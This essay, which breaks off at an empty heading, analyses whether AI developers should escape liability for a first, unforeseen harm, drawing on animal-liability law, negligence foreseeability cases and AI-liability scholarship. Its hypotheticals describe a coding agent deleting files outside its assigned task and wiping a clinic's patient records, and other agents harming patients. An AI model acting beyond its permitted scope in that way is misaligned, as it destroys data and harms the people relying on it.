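# Should developers of novel AI systems get one free failure before liability attaches?

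## The one-bite rule and the basic forms of liability

Under the one-bite rule, when a dog that has never bitten anyone injures a person, the owner pays only if he or she knew that the dog had a dangerous tendency or, in many versions of the rule, should have known. If the owner had no reason to suspect the dog, the victim usually bears the loss. The rule comes from the common law, the judge-made law of England and the United States.

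The developer of a new artificial intelligence (AI) system can be in much the same position as that owner. Sooner or later some system will injure someone in a way that no earlier system did. The first serious harm from a hazard that had not injured anyone before is a first failure. If the developer pays nothing for it because the law treats the danger as unknown at the time, that is a free failure. Whether courts allow free failures, and whether they should, depends on a few legal ideas that are easiest to see in the old cases about animals.

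### The dog with a clean record

The slogan dates back to at least 1885, when the New York City Court, in *Laverty v. Hogan*, repeated the Scottish judge Lord Cockburn's remark that "every dog is entitled to at least one worry" (an attack on sheep). The court extended the idea to attacks on people, saying that every dog was entitled to one bite and every bull to one gore.

As a summary of the law, this is misleading because liability depends on what the owner had reason to believe, and a bite is only one way of learning that a dog is dangerous. The Vermont Supreme Court (1963) rejected the idea that an owner is "immune until actual injury has been inflicted". Nolo's *Understanding the "One-Bite" Rule for Dogs*, a guide for the public, gives examples of what can put an owner on notice. Growling and snapping at strangers can be enough, as can a friendly dog's habit of jumping on guests, but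 barking alone usually isn't. Even an earlier bite may not be enough, and a Pennsylvania court discounted one because the dog might have been reacting to a kick.

An owner who did not know that a dog was dangerous can still be liable if he should have known, as the New York Court of Appeals' *Flanders v. Goodfellow* (2025) illustrates. In December 2018 a dog of about 70 pounds slipped past one of its owners at the front door and bit Rebecca Flanders, a postal carrier, in the shoulder. She needed several operations. The owner testified that he had never seen the dog growl or bare its teeth. Two other postal workers swore that on their rounds it had snarled, slammed into the window and tried to bite them through the glass, loudly enough for anyone at home to notice. The lower courts dismissed the case because nothing showed that the owners had been at home to see this. The Court of Appeals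 sent it to trial without deciding whether the owners were liable, holding that a jury could find that they should have known.

A defendant has actual notice of a danger if they knew about it, and constructive notice if they should have known. If New York had required actual notice, Flanders would have had to persuade a jury that the owners were lying or had forgotten. Under constructive notice, honest ignorance is not a defense if a reasonable owner would have noticed the danger.

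In English law, the *Animals Act 1971* makes the keeper of an animal from an ordinarily harmless species liable without proof of carelessness, but only if the animal's dangerous characteristics "were known to that keeper" or to certain people in the keeper's service or household. The Court of Appeal faced a hard case in *Ford v Seymour-Williams* (2021). Lisa Ford, a groom, was riding a horse called Tommy at a hunt meeting when he stopped, reared and fell backwards on top of her. The horse died within minutes, probably of heart or circulatory failure. Everyone in the case knew that horses rear, and the keeper conceded that he would have been liable if Tommy had reared out of disobedience. But the court held that the keeper had to know of the particular circumstance that set off the behaviour. The two equestrian experts had never known a catastrophic internal injury to make a horse rear, so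 Ford recovered nothing.

Her claim, which alleged no fault, failed under a strict-liability statute. A free failure can therefore occur outside negligence law, wherever a rule includes a knowledge requirement. The outcome also depended on how specifically the court described the danger. It was common knowledge that horses rear, but the riders had never come across a horse rearing when its heart failed, which the veterinary experts accepted as possible.

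Knowledge of how a kind of animal behaves can sometimes substitute for knowledge of the individual animal. In *Welsh v Stokes*, an earlier English case that the Court of Appeal recalled, a "sensible" horse with no history of misbehaviour reared and fell on a trainee. The keeper was liable because he knew how horses in general behave in such circumstances. A New York court took the opposite approach in *Bard v. Jahnke* (2006), where a breeding bull loose in a barn charged a carpenter whom nobody had warned. The court refused to infer from the general character of bulls that the farmer should have known this one was dangerous. The New York approach would favour a developer whose new model has a clean record but whose earlier models did not.

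### Wild animals and the dog-bite statutes

The one-bite rule does not protect the owner of a wild animal, such as a tiger. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, a teaching handout, reproduces the rules from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of US law on compensation for injuries that courts often follow. The owner of a wild animal is liable for the physical harm it causes, whatever the owner knew. For other animals, this liability applies only if the owner knows, or has reason to know, of a dangerous tendency abnormal for that category of animal. The English Act makes a similar distinction for any species that is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and whose grown animals are likely to do severe damage unless restrained.

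Under these rules the temperament of the individual animal hardly matters. Exchange Chambers' *Claims under the Animals Act 1971 and how to defeat them* cites a 1957 case in which the court judged tame circus elephants by the habits of their species, regardless of their training. According to Oxford University Press' *Animals*, a textbook chapter, an English keeper is liable even if the elephant merely stumbles into someone. American law can be narrower. Under the official jury instructions in Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003), the injury must come from a dangerous tendency that is characteristic of that kind of animal or that its possessor had reason to know about.

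It is tempting to say that a powerful new AI system is a tiger and leave it there. The comparison is weaker than it looks. Tiger keepers pay for the first mauling because people have known about tigers for a very long time. The rule dispenses with knowledge of the individual animal and takes knowledge of the species for granted, whereas with a new kind of AI system the species is the very thing nobody has experience of. (The wider American doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, which covers uncommon activities that stay highly risky despite reasonable care, has a foreseeability condition of its own.)

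Most US legislatures have replaced at least part of the one-bite rule. *Table of Dog Bite Strict Liability Statutes* (Wisch and Conley, 2025) lists about 36 states whose statutes make owners liable whether or not they knew their dog was vicious. Nolo lists 18 states and the District of Columbia that still use the one-bite rule in some form. Maryland, North Carolina, Oregon and Tennessee appear on both lists because their statutes replaced only part of the rule.

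Even the states that made the change seldom went all the way:

- In California the statute covers only bites, and in Colorado only bites that cause serious injury or death.
- In Alabama an owner who proves that he or she had no knowledge of any danger pays only the victim's actual expenses.
- In Oregon the owner always pays the victim's economic losses, but pays for everything else only if careless or on notice.
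- In Maryland proof that the dog caused the injury creates a presumption that the owner knew or should have known, and the owner may try to rebut it.

Legislatures have therefore already tried several stopping places between a free bite and full liability.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. The injured person has to prove that the defendant owed a duty to take care, that the defendant breached that duty by being less careful than a reasonable person would have been, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates.

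A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary of recent English guidance, gives the example of software that helps radiologists read scans. The developer may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. It breaches that duty if, for example, it skips tests that a careful developer would have run. To prove causation, a patient whose tumour was missed must show that it would probably have been found without the software's error. The damage is the worsening of the patient's illness during the delay.

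Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated harm of that kind. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a 2026 article on AI agents, explains that US courts consider foreseeability under three of the four elements of negligence, namely duty, breach and proximate cause (the rule that cuts off liability for remote consequences). A developer whose system fails in a truly novel way therefore has three chances to defeat the claim by arguing that the harm was unforeseeable.

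Animal owners can often be liable in negligence as well as under the special rules for animals. An English court found a man negligent for failing to control or train a pack of terriers that bit a neighbour's child. Vermont relies on negligence alone because its Supreme Court has ruled out strict liability for dog owners. New York relied on strict liability alone for nineteen years. Under *Bard*, an owner without notice of an animal's vicious tendency could not be sued even for negligence. The New York Court of Appeals overruled that part of *Bard* in Flanders's case, partly because the old rule gave owners "little reason" to find out what their animals were like.

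Strict liability is liability for causing harm, without proof that the defendant was careless. The victim must still prove that the defendant's animal, activity or product caused the harm, and the defendant can still raise defences, so a person who provoked the dog will often lose. A victim cannot appeal to a general principle of strict liability. Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, quotes the *Restatement*'s concession that the law contains only a range of specific strict-liability doctrines. Outside those doctrines, the person who suffers a loss that is nobody's fault generally bears it, in English law too, as Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) explains.

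Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries caused by defective products. In its strict form, the victim must prove that the product was defective but not that the maker was careless. How far it covers AI is uncertain. A&O Shearman reports that the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 will generally apply only where the AI is part of a physical product, such as a self-driving car, and not to software supplied alone or as a service. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has announced a review of this point. Some product liability regimes also allow a development risk defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time.

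### What a free failure can mean

People who debate whether AI developers should get a free failure often mean different things by it. One meaning is a rule that requires actual notice, under which a developer is liable only for dangers it knew about. This is how the one-bite rule is popularly understood, but no general rule of US or English negligence law gives AI developers such protection. The ordinary test in both countries includes what the defendant should have known, so a developer that never looked for a danger cannot rely on its ignorance alone. According to Lawfare, a court applying negligence to AI would look at whether the creators were careful enough in design, testing, deployment and maintenance.

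The foreseeability requirement can also create a free failure as a side effect, because the victim may be unable to prove that a reasonable developer would have foreseen the harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) expects developers to argue that the harm was unforeseeable because the specific causal pathway was novel or obscure.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts with government backing, published a statement on liability for AI harms under English law. According to A&O Shearman, the panel thinks it unlikely that the developer of a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which other companies build products) would owe a duty of care for harm from "unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses". This leaves a modest gap in liability if "insufficiently tested" covers only tests that a downstream company skipped, but a much larger one if it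 also covers tests that the model's own developer skipped. The statement is not law, though Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes that English judges have adopted the panel's earlier statements. Pinsent Masons report that the panel also thought a developer is more likely to be liable for harm its system causes the more the system can do without human input.

Scholars have proposed ways to narrow the gap without abandoning negligence. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that opacity and unpredictability result from developers' design choices, so courts should relax the foreseeability standard in the victim's favour. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries when a model's behaviour resembles seriously wrongful human conduct.

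The remaining possibility is a statutory immunity or defence. Florida's dog law has a small one. According to Wisch and Conley, an owner who prominently displays an easily readable "Bad Dog" sign is not liable under the statute for a bite, unless the victim is under six. A legislature could protect AI developers in a similar way, for instance if they publish a warning or pass a set test. Such a defence can protect defendants more broadly than the foreseeability requirement does, because it can cover dangers they knew about, just as the Florida owner may know that the dog bites.

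Negligence law does not require actual notice, so the serious dispute is over how much liability the foreseeability requirement allows and whether legislatures should strengthen or weaken that requirement.

### Three kinds of first failure

How a first failure comes out under each rule depends on what the developer knew, or could have found out, before release.

Suppose a company's testers find that its coding agent sometimes deletes files outside its assigned task. The company releases it anyway, and the agent wipes a clinic's patient records. The company knew of the danger even though nobody had suffered this harm before.

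Suppose instead that a company releases an AI medical assistant without testing it on questions about children, and the assistant recommends an adult dose for a toddler. Nobody at the company knew of the problem, but an afternoon of ordinary testing would have revealed it, so it was a discoverable hazard.

Suppose a company tests its purchasing agent thoroughly and releases it. A year later, a rival releases an agent with an entirely new design, and the two agents interact in a way that shuts down a hospital's supply orders. If no test available when the company released its agent would have revealed the danger, it was an undiscoverable hazard.

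| Source of the first failure | If the law required actual notice | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known danger | Developer pays | Developer pays if it was careless to release the system in that state | Developer pays |
| Discoverable hazard | Free failure | Developer pays if reasonable care included the test that would have found it | Developer pays |
| Undiscoverable hazard | Free failure | Free failure | Developer pays, unless the particular doctrine requires foreseeability or allows a defence |

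Lawyers will fight over the line between the last two rows. The purchasing company will say that it could not test against an agent that did not exist. The hospital will reply that the company could have tested against a crude stand-in, and that the real danger was agents reacting badly to one another, which anyone might have anticipated. Under negligence, the hospital has to prove this, usually from records that the developer holds.

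## What counts as notice of a danger

The hospital and the purchasing company disagree about whether the company had constructive notice of the danger, meaning that a reasonable person in its position, with the knowledge and skill that the position calls for, would have known of it at the time. Nobody claims that the company actually knew.

Under this test, a court has to ignore whatever people learned after the accident. It still has to decide whether an ordinary person or a specialist sets the standard, and how broadly to describe the danger. Judges have reached opposite results on the second question in cases with rather similar facts.

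### Duty, breach and proximate cause

American courts consider foreseeability in three elements of negligence, and the judge decides one of them, duty. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), which Abungu treats as the foundational case, a railway guard accidentally dislodged a package of fireworks, which fell and exploded, injuring a distant bystander, Helen Palsgraf. Judge Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could reasonably have predicted that the guard's act would hurt her. Arizona and Wisconsin have since removed foreseeability from the duty question. Most states keep it, and most courts ask whether the particular injury or risk was foreseeable. Only a handful consistently ask whether the conduct created some general range of harm, which is much easier for a victim to show.

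At the breach stage, the jury decides whether the defendant was careless. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, 2017) sets out the best-known formula, B < PL, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than P times L. If a $1,000 precaution would prevent a $1 million loss, omitting it is careless once the chance of the accident exceeds one in a thousand. A reasonable person would have put the probability of an unforeseeable danger near zero, so hardly any precaution against it would have seemed worth its cost.

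Most courts don't require the exact injury to be foreseeable at this stage. Abungu repeats an example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers in a parked car, but both drivers are equally negligent because they exposed others to the same dangers.

To decide proximate cause, the jury compares the injury with the risk that made the conduct careless. A claim can fail because the type of injury, the chain of events or the identity of the victim was too unexpected. Kowert describes a 1910 Kentucky case in which a railway spilled gasoline into a street. The railway would be liable if a man had ignited the gasoline by carelessly lighting a cigar, but not if he had thrown the match on purpose, because the court considered setting the fire deliberately to be unforeseeable. Kowert thinks this way of escaping all liability is disappearing, as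 courts increasingly let juries divide the blame among everyone at fault.

### The ampoules at Chesterfield

*Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) is a clear example of a free failure in English law. On 13 October 1947, two men had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield, one for a damaged knee cartilage and the other for a hydrocele, a swelling around the testicle. Both received a spinal anaesthetic and were permanently paralysed from the waist down. The Court of Appeal awarded them no damages.

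The anaesthetic came in sealed glass ampoules whose outer surface was not sterile, so a needle that brushed against the glass could carry infection into a patient. To prevent this, the hospital's senior anaesthetist began storing the ampoules in phenol, a disinfectant. His junior colleague, Dr Graham, thought about it for some time and then did the same. Phenol seeped through cracks into two ampoules, and Graham injected the contaminated anaesthetic into the men's spines.

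Graham knew that a cracked ampoule could let phenol in. He called it a "terribly serious danger" and inspected every ampoule before using it. But he didn't know that a crack could be too fine to see or feel. The trial judge found that competent anaesthetists in 1947 generally didn't know it either, since the first book to alert the profession in Britain appeared in 1951. Graham therefore had neither actual nor constructive notice of that danger.

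Lord Justice Denning (later Lord Denning) warned against looking at the accident "with 1954 spectacles". He also said that a hospital which kept up the practice after the 1951 warning could not complain if a court found it negligent. The accident to these two men revealed the danger and in effect gave the notice on which any later patient could sue, but the men themselves received no compensation.

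A test could have revealed the problem, though. Some hospitals dyed their phenol a deep colour so that a leak would show, as did the ampoules' manufacturer. Graham need only have asked a nurse to use a deep dye, which the defence conceded would probably have exposed the contamination.

Lord Justice Somervell thought this helped the defence. A doctor with any idea that the dye might protect his patients would have had every reason to order it. That is good evidence of Graham's honest ignorance, but it doesn't settle whether he should have known. On that question the court relied on other facts. Graham had never heard of deep dyeing, the only British paper anyone could find on storing ampoules in this way didn't mention it, and he could rely to some extent on his senior colleague. The hazard in *Roe* is therefore hard to classify as discoverable or undiscoverable, because a test existed and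 cost almost nothing, but reasonable care at the time did not include it.

Someone in the hospital was probably careless as well. Denning accepted that somebody must have jolted the ampoules to crack them. But that person could have expected only to lose some anaesthetic, because anyone who noticed a crack would throw the ampoule away. Denning decided duty, causation and remoteness all by asking whether the harm was "within the risk" that the carelessness created, and he concluded that paralysis was outside it.

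### The same fire, twice

English law was once stricter with careless defendants. Under *Re Polemis*, a 1921 decision, a negligent defendant was liable for every direct consequence, foreseeable or not. In that case a board fell into a ship's hold and struck a spark, which ignited petrol vapour and destroyed the ship. The charterers paid for the ship, although nobody could have expected the board to cause a spark.

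The Privy Council, a court in London that then heard appeals from Australia, abandoned this rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), usually called *Wagon Mound No. 1*. In October 1951 the engineers of the *Wagon Mound*, a ship in Sydney Harbour, carelessly let furnace oil overflow into the water, and it drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Two days later it caught fire. The Privy Council rejected the wharf owner's negligence claim. The trial judge had found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. At trial, the wharf owner's lawyers had insisted that the liquid must have been petrol because it had burned.

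The oil had also fouled the wharf's slipways, and that damage was foreseeable. Under *Polemis*, this might have been enough to make the defendant pay for the fire as well. The judges imagined a careless act that causes unforeseeable damage to two people, A and C, and some trivial foreseeable damage to A alone. It would be hard to defend a rule that let A recover for the unforeseeable damage but not C, who had suffered the same kind of damage. The judges concluded that a defendant is liable only for damage "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen".

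The owners of two ships moored at the wharf then sued over the same fire. In 1966, they kept their awards of £80,000 and £1,000 in the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*. This time the trial judge had found that the *Wagon Mound*'s officers would have thought the oil very difficult, but not impossible, to ignite on water.

The evidence changed because the two plaintiffs, the wharf owner and the shipowners, had different interests. The wharf owner's manager had let welding continue while oil surrounded the wharf. If the ship's engineers should have foreseen a fire, perhaps he should have too, and in New South Wales at that time a plaintiff whose own carelessness contributed to the damage recovered nothing. The wharf owner therefore had good reason not to argue that the fire was foreseeable, while the shipowners could argue it freely. A finding that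 a danger was unforeseeable depends partly on who had an interest in proving otherwise, so this one does not simply record what science knew in 1951.

*Wagon Mound No. 2* is also the leading decision on small risks. Fifteen years earlier, in *Bolton v. Stone*, the House of Lords had refused to hold a cricket club liable when a ball flew out of the ground and hit a woman in the road. Balls had reached that road about six times in 28 years, so another was foreseeable, but the chance of one hitting somebody was tiny. The Privy Council held that *Bolton* did not excuse ignoring every small risk, because a reasonable person ignores a real risk only with a good reason, such as the expense of removing it. The *Wagon Mound*'s engineer had no such reason, since spilling the oil was an offence and wasted money.

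Suppose the engineer had put the chance of a fire at one in ten thousand. With £81,000 of damage to the two ships, the expected loss would be only £8.10. But stopping the leak would have saved money, so even that small expected loss is enough under B < PL. The Privy Council therefore asked only whether there was a "real risk" that a properly qualified engineer would have recognised.

The two decisions are compatible, even though a cheap precaution counted against the engineer and in Graham's favour. The engineer should have known that oil on water could burn, and once he had notice of that possibility he needed a reason for doing nothing. The court found that Graham had no reason to suspect that invisible cracks existed.

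### Burns, explosions and splashes

If the defendant only has to foresee the kind of harm, liability depends on what counts as a kind. British courts took opposite approaches to this question in two 1963 decisions.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a House of Lords case, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for tea and left an open manhole under a tent with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went in to explore. The younger boy tripped over a lamp and knocked it into the hole, where the paraffin vaporised and exploded. Flames rose 30 feet, and he was terribly burned. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion. According to the case comment *Remoteness of Damages*, counsel for the Post Office accepted that minor burning might have been foreseeable but argued that a 30-foot flame was different in kind.

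The Scottish courts had dismissed the claim, but all five Law Lords disagreed. A boy playing with a paraffin lamp might well burn himself, and Lord Guest said an explosion was just one way of being burned. Lord Jenkins imagined a boy who tipped a lamp over himself. The boy would recover damages if his clothes caught fire, but on the Post Office's argument he would get nothing if the lamp exploded in his face.

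The Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963) nine months later. A workman had knocked an asbestos cement cover into a bath of molten sodium cyanide at 800°C. Nobody was alarmed, and two men stepped closer to see where it had gone. A minute or two later, the liquid erupted and burned Doughty, who had come in to deliver a message. Experiments later showed that above 500°C the material releases water, which turns to steam. Factories had used such covers for more than twenty years without anyone realising this.

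Doughty's counsel relied on *Hughes*. He argued that everyone knew an object falling into the bath could splash hot liquid onto a bystander, and that the eruption was merely a bigger splash. The court rejected this and set aside the £150 Doughty had won at trial. Lord Pearce, who sat in both cases, had called the exploding lamp in *Hughes* "a variant of the foreseeable", but he thought it "quite unrealistic" to describe the cyanide eruption that way.

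In each of these accidents there is a broad description under which the danger was foreseeable and a narrow one under which it was not:

| Accident | Broad description | Narrow description | Did the victim recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampoules | Phenol entering through a crack | Phenol entering through an invisible crack | No |
| Manhole | Burns from a paraffin lamp | Burns from exploding paraffin vapour | Yes |
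| Cyanide bath | Burns from liquid thrown out of the bath | Burns from a chemical eruption under the surface | No |

The outcomes depend on whether the defendant was careless about the danger that caused the injury. In *Hughes* the workmen were careless, since they should have kept children such as the injured boy away from the lamps. In *Doughty*, as Lord Justice Diplock pointed out, the employer's only duty concerning the cover was to prevent a splash. A splash would have travelled about a foot, and none had touched Doughty. The employer could have lowered the cover into the bath deliberately without being negligent, so it made no difference that somebody did it by accident. *Roe* fits this pattern too, because Graham had taken what seemed to be proper care against the cracks he knew about.

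This is probably the best way to reconcile the cases, but it doesn't solve the problem. Diplock could find no breach of duty only because he described the employer's duty in terms of splashes. If he had described it as a duty to keep hot liquid off bystanders, Doughty would have had a much better case. Judges have no rule for choosing a description, and with a new technology each side will have several to choose from. Abungu wants judges in AI cases to take the broad view when they decide on duty, and to accept as foreseeable that an autonomous agent may physically injure someone by malfunctioning, pursuing the wrong goal or falling into the wrong hands.

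### Experts, tests and bad habits

The gap in *Roe* was so wide partly because the court compared Graham with an ordinary competent anaesthetist. Manufacturers are held to a higher standard. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, held makers of asbestos insulation to the knowledge and skill of an expert. The claim came from a worker who had developed asbestosis and mesothelioma after 33 years of exposure. An expert keeps up with published research, and a maker must also test its products in proportion to the dangers they pose. These companies had not tested for harmful effects and had ignored research that had been public for over thirty years. The court imposed strict product liability, but it used the expert standard to decide what the companies should have known, which a negligence court must also decide.

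Under that standard, the firm that made the cover in *Doughty* might have found it harder to avoid liability than the employer that bought it. The court excused the employer, which had bought a widely used product from a reputable supplier. A maker that sold covers for use over baths at 800°C could have tested one by dropping it in, and a single test would have revealed the danger because the reaction occurred every time. But a reasonable maker might not have thought of that test, because nobody meant the cover to go into the bath.

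A company can't defend itself merely by showing that its competitors were equally lax. The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. In March 1928 two tugs towing coal barges passed the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather and met a gale off the New Jersey coast, where each lost a barge. The masters of four other tows had taken shelter at the breakwater, partly because of a radio forecast. The two tugs didn't receive it because the private radios their crews had brought aboard were broken. According to the passage of the judgment reproduced in Whitney's *Economics 319*, only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, although a suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable.

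Judge Learned Hand held that the tugs were unfit for the voyage without radio receivers. He wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The owner was unaware of the coming gale only because it had not bought the receivers that would have warned the tugs' masters.

The decision is a limited precedent for first failures. Everyone knew about gales, and captains needed the radio only to learn when to expect one. A victim of a new hazard must first prove that reasonable people would have looked for an unknown danger. Only then may it help that an industry's failure to look is no excuse. Evidence of good practice elsewhere isn't conclusive either. The patients in *Roe* showed that other hospitals used dye, but that wasn't enough to win their case.

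In a case reproduced in Open Casebook's *24 B. Supplemental Chapters*, a New York appeals court came close to creating a one-bite rule for landlords. It held that a landlord had no duty to replace ordinary shower glass unless a complaint from the tenant or a similar accident in the building had given him notice. The state's highest court reversed the decision in *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982) because a jury could infer from other landlords' use of safety glass that this landlord should have replaced his.

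### The argument for requiring notice

The defence of the notice requirement begins with the claim that nobody can guard against what nobody could have known, which holds only when the precaution depends on knowing how the accident will happen. Many precautions work without that knowledge. Deep dye would have revealed phenol in the anaesthetic however it had got there, and a barrier around the cyanide bath would have protected Doughty even if nobody understood the chemistry. What people could have known also depends on how hard they were obliged to look. Defenders of negligence can fairly answer that general precautions have no natural limit, since every furnace could have a thicker barrier. Diplock complained that the trial judge's reasoning would let employers use the furnace only "at their peril".

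A further argument is that liability can't guide conduct when there was no precaution to take. If Graham could not have known about invisible cracks, making the hospital pay would not have led him to act differently. Yet in the same judgment Denning feared that liability for every mishap would stifle initiative and make doctors think more of their own safety than of their patients' good. If the prospect of paying for unknowable harms would make doctors reluctant to try new techniques, then liability does affect conduct. It affects whether people do something risky, and perhaps how much they investigate it beforehand, even when it can't affect how carefully they do it. That effect may be bad, as Denning thought, but this depends on the activity.

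Limiting liability to foreseeable dangers can also be defended as fair, apart from its effect on incentives. In *Wagon Mound No. 1* the Privy Council thought it "too harsh a rule" to make people answer for more than the probable consequences of their acts. One reply is that someone has to bear the loss, and the two patients in Chesterfield were at least as blameless as the hospital. Lord Justice Harman conceded in *Doughty* that it might well be desirable for employers to insure their workers against such accidents, but he didn't think a court could achieve that through the law of negligence.

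Defenders of the notice requirement say that accidents look predictable once they have happened, so courts need a firm rule to protect defendants from hindsight. The psychological claim has good support. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave people evidence about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. One group decided in a mock planning hearing, before any flood, whether the city should take the precaution. A second group saw parallel evidence in a mock trial, after a flood had damaged a riverside property, and decided whether the city had been negligent not to take it. Only 24% of the first group wanted the precaution, but 57% of the second found the city negligent. A third group heard a version of the trial designed to reduce hindsight bias, but the changes made no significant difference.

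If real juries behave like this, they will sometimes blame a defendant for a decision that most of the jurors would have made themselves. But this doesn't clearly favour negligence over strict liability, because hindsight distorts judgments about what was foreseeable, and a court applying pure strict liability doesn't have to make them. Denning's remedy was for judges to stay on their guard, but the third group's results give some reason to doubt that this is enough.

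A better safeguard is evidence of how people behaved before they knew the outcome. In *Doughty* two men leaned over the bath after the cover had gone in, which they probably would not have done if anyone had expected an eruption. The manager of the Sydney wharf stopped the welding when he saw the oil, made inquiries, and restarted only when he was told it was safe. Hand relied on the four tows that had sheltered from the gale, and said that courts seldom have such good evidence from impartial experts. With a first failure, there may be no comparable developer whose behavior a court can examine. If only one company has built the system, the best evidence of what a careful developer would have noticed may be that company's own test results and internal messages.

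## What AI developers know before the first incident

AI companies have written a great deal about what their systems might do wrong, both in published risk frameworks, test results and warnings and in internal records that a plaintiff's lawyers can demand during a lawsuit. Dr Graham's profession had nothing comparable on invisible cracks in 1947. But nobody, including the companies, can predict exactly what a modern AI system will do. A court would probably find a first AI failure foreseeable if it looked mainly at the warnings, but it might not if it focused on this unpredictability.

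### Who chose the opacity?

Programmers write the rules that an ordinary program follows, but a modern AI model is an enormous array of numbers that a training process adjusts until the model performs well. Even its builders usually can't trace why it produced a particular output. Many legal scholars think this creates a problem for negligence law, because if the builders could not foresee the system's behaviour, a reasonable person presumably couldn't either.

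Abungu argues that developers choose to make AI systems opaque and independent. Engineers routinely define a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore the rest. In an example he borrows, the designer of a coffee machine thinks about water, beans and coffee, but not about where the beans come from. On his account, AI developers define their task as getting accurate results and leave out whether anyone can follow the reasoning. They could use decision trees or written rules, which people can read, but these tend to be less accurate. Developers also choose to give a system independence when they use reinforcement learning. They specify a reward and let the model find its own ways to obtain it, which means giving up control over its methods.

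This is why he wants judges to take the broad view of foreseeable harm when they decide whether a duty exists. The rule would cover only personal injuries caused by agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no supervision. The victim would not have to trace the injury to a particular design choice.

Abungu imagines a hospital whose AI agent assigns operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a cardiac patient down the list, and the patient dies. In a state such as New York, where judges examine duty case by case, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this interaction between its planning software and this hospital's data, and it might win before a jury heard any evidence. Under Abungu's rule, the judge would ask only whether the agent's malfunction had injured someone. Kentucky's courts have already moved away from the case-by-case approach, mainly because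 judges had been dismissing too many claims. Oregon's courts in effect presume foreseeability at this stage, so Abungu's rule would change nothing there.

Abungu's rule would still allow free failures. A developer that loses on the question of duty could make much the same argument to the jury on breach and proximate cause. Abungu wants to preserve that option because he thinks juries treat both sides fairly. Victims would have a much better chance of reaching a jury, which would also strengthen their position in settlement talks.

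The premise about design choices is only partly true. A clinic that wants to predict which patients will miss appointments can choose between a readable model and an opaque one. But nobody has built a decision tree that writes software as today's agents do, so for the agents Abungu has in mind, the realistic alternative to an opaque model was no agent. He comes close to conceding this when he writes that the choices that made the models opaque are the reason the technology works as it does. Companies also fund research into understanding their models, which Abungu regards as a belated reaction to problems the companies created. That may be fair, but a company that tries to understand its model and fails is not obviously using its ignorance as an excuse.

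Choosing to build an unpredictable system is also different from foreseeing an injury. Abungu points out that courts sometimes shift the burden of proof to a defendant whose own conduct left the plaintiff without evidence. One case he cites is *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and son drowned in a California motel pool. The motel had provided no lifeguard, so nobody saw what happened. By analogy, a developer whose opaque model leaves a victim unable to show what went wrong might have to prove that its own carelessness was not to blame. That seems reasonable, but it settles only who must explain the accident. It doesn't establish that the developer could have foreseen the injury, whereas the danger of drowning in a pool was already well known.

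A developer that can't predict what its system will do can still know what the system can access. A driver who wears a blindfold can't tell which pedestrian he will hit, but he can foresee hitting one. Likewise, anyone who gives an unpredictable agent permission to delete files can foresee the loss of files. The developer chooses what to permit, and it can require a person to approve every deletion or keep a copy of whatever the agent deletes, even if it doesn't understand how the model works internally.

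Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, reaches a similar conclusion without blaming anyone for the opacity. He accepts that people often can't foresee how a system will respond to a particular input, but he thinks the type of output is generally foreseeable with existing systems, and he complains that some legal scholars exaggerate AI's unpredictability. As Abungu reads him, a developer can be liable in negligence if a reasonable developer would have foreseen the category of harm, so the law needs to be adjusted rather than replaced.

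Herbosch also observes that errors are unavoidable if people use a system often enough. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder once in every million tasks, and customers run ten million tasks. The expected number of errors is ten, and if the errors are independent, the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. A developer that knew the error rate could not call the accident unforeseeable merely because it didn't know which task would cause it. This reasoning applies only if somebody knows this kind of error can happen, and with a wholly new hazard nobody does.

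His claim is also more convincing for some systems than for others. He confines his article to AI that performs specific tasks. A spam filter can fail in only a few ways, such as losing an important email. Ramakrishnan stresses that developers of foundation models have a far harder time foreseeing how others will misuse or modify them, because people use these models for so many purposes. Saying that a model's "type of output" is foreseeable is not very informative if the same model can tutor a child, negotiate a contract and run a server.

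Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, disagrees with Herbosch about some failures. Ramakrishnan quotes him as arguing that current science can neither predict nor prevent the behaviours that cause them, so a court can't name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a system at all may be careless. The companies knew about many dangers, and this disagreement matters only for the ones they didn't know about.

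### What the companies have already put in writing

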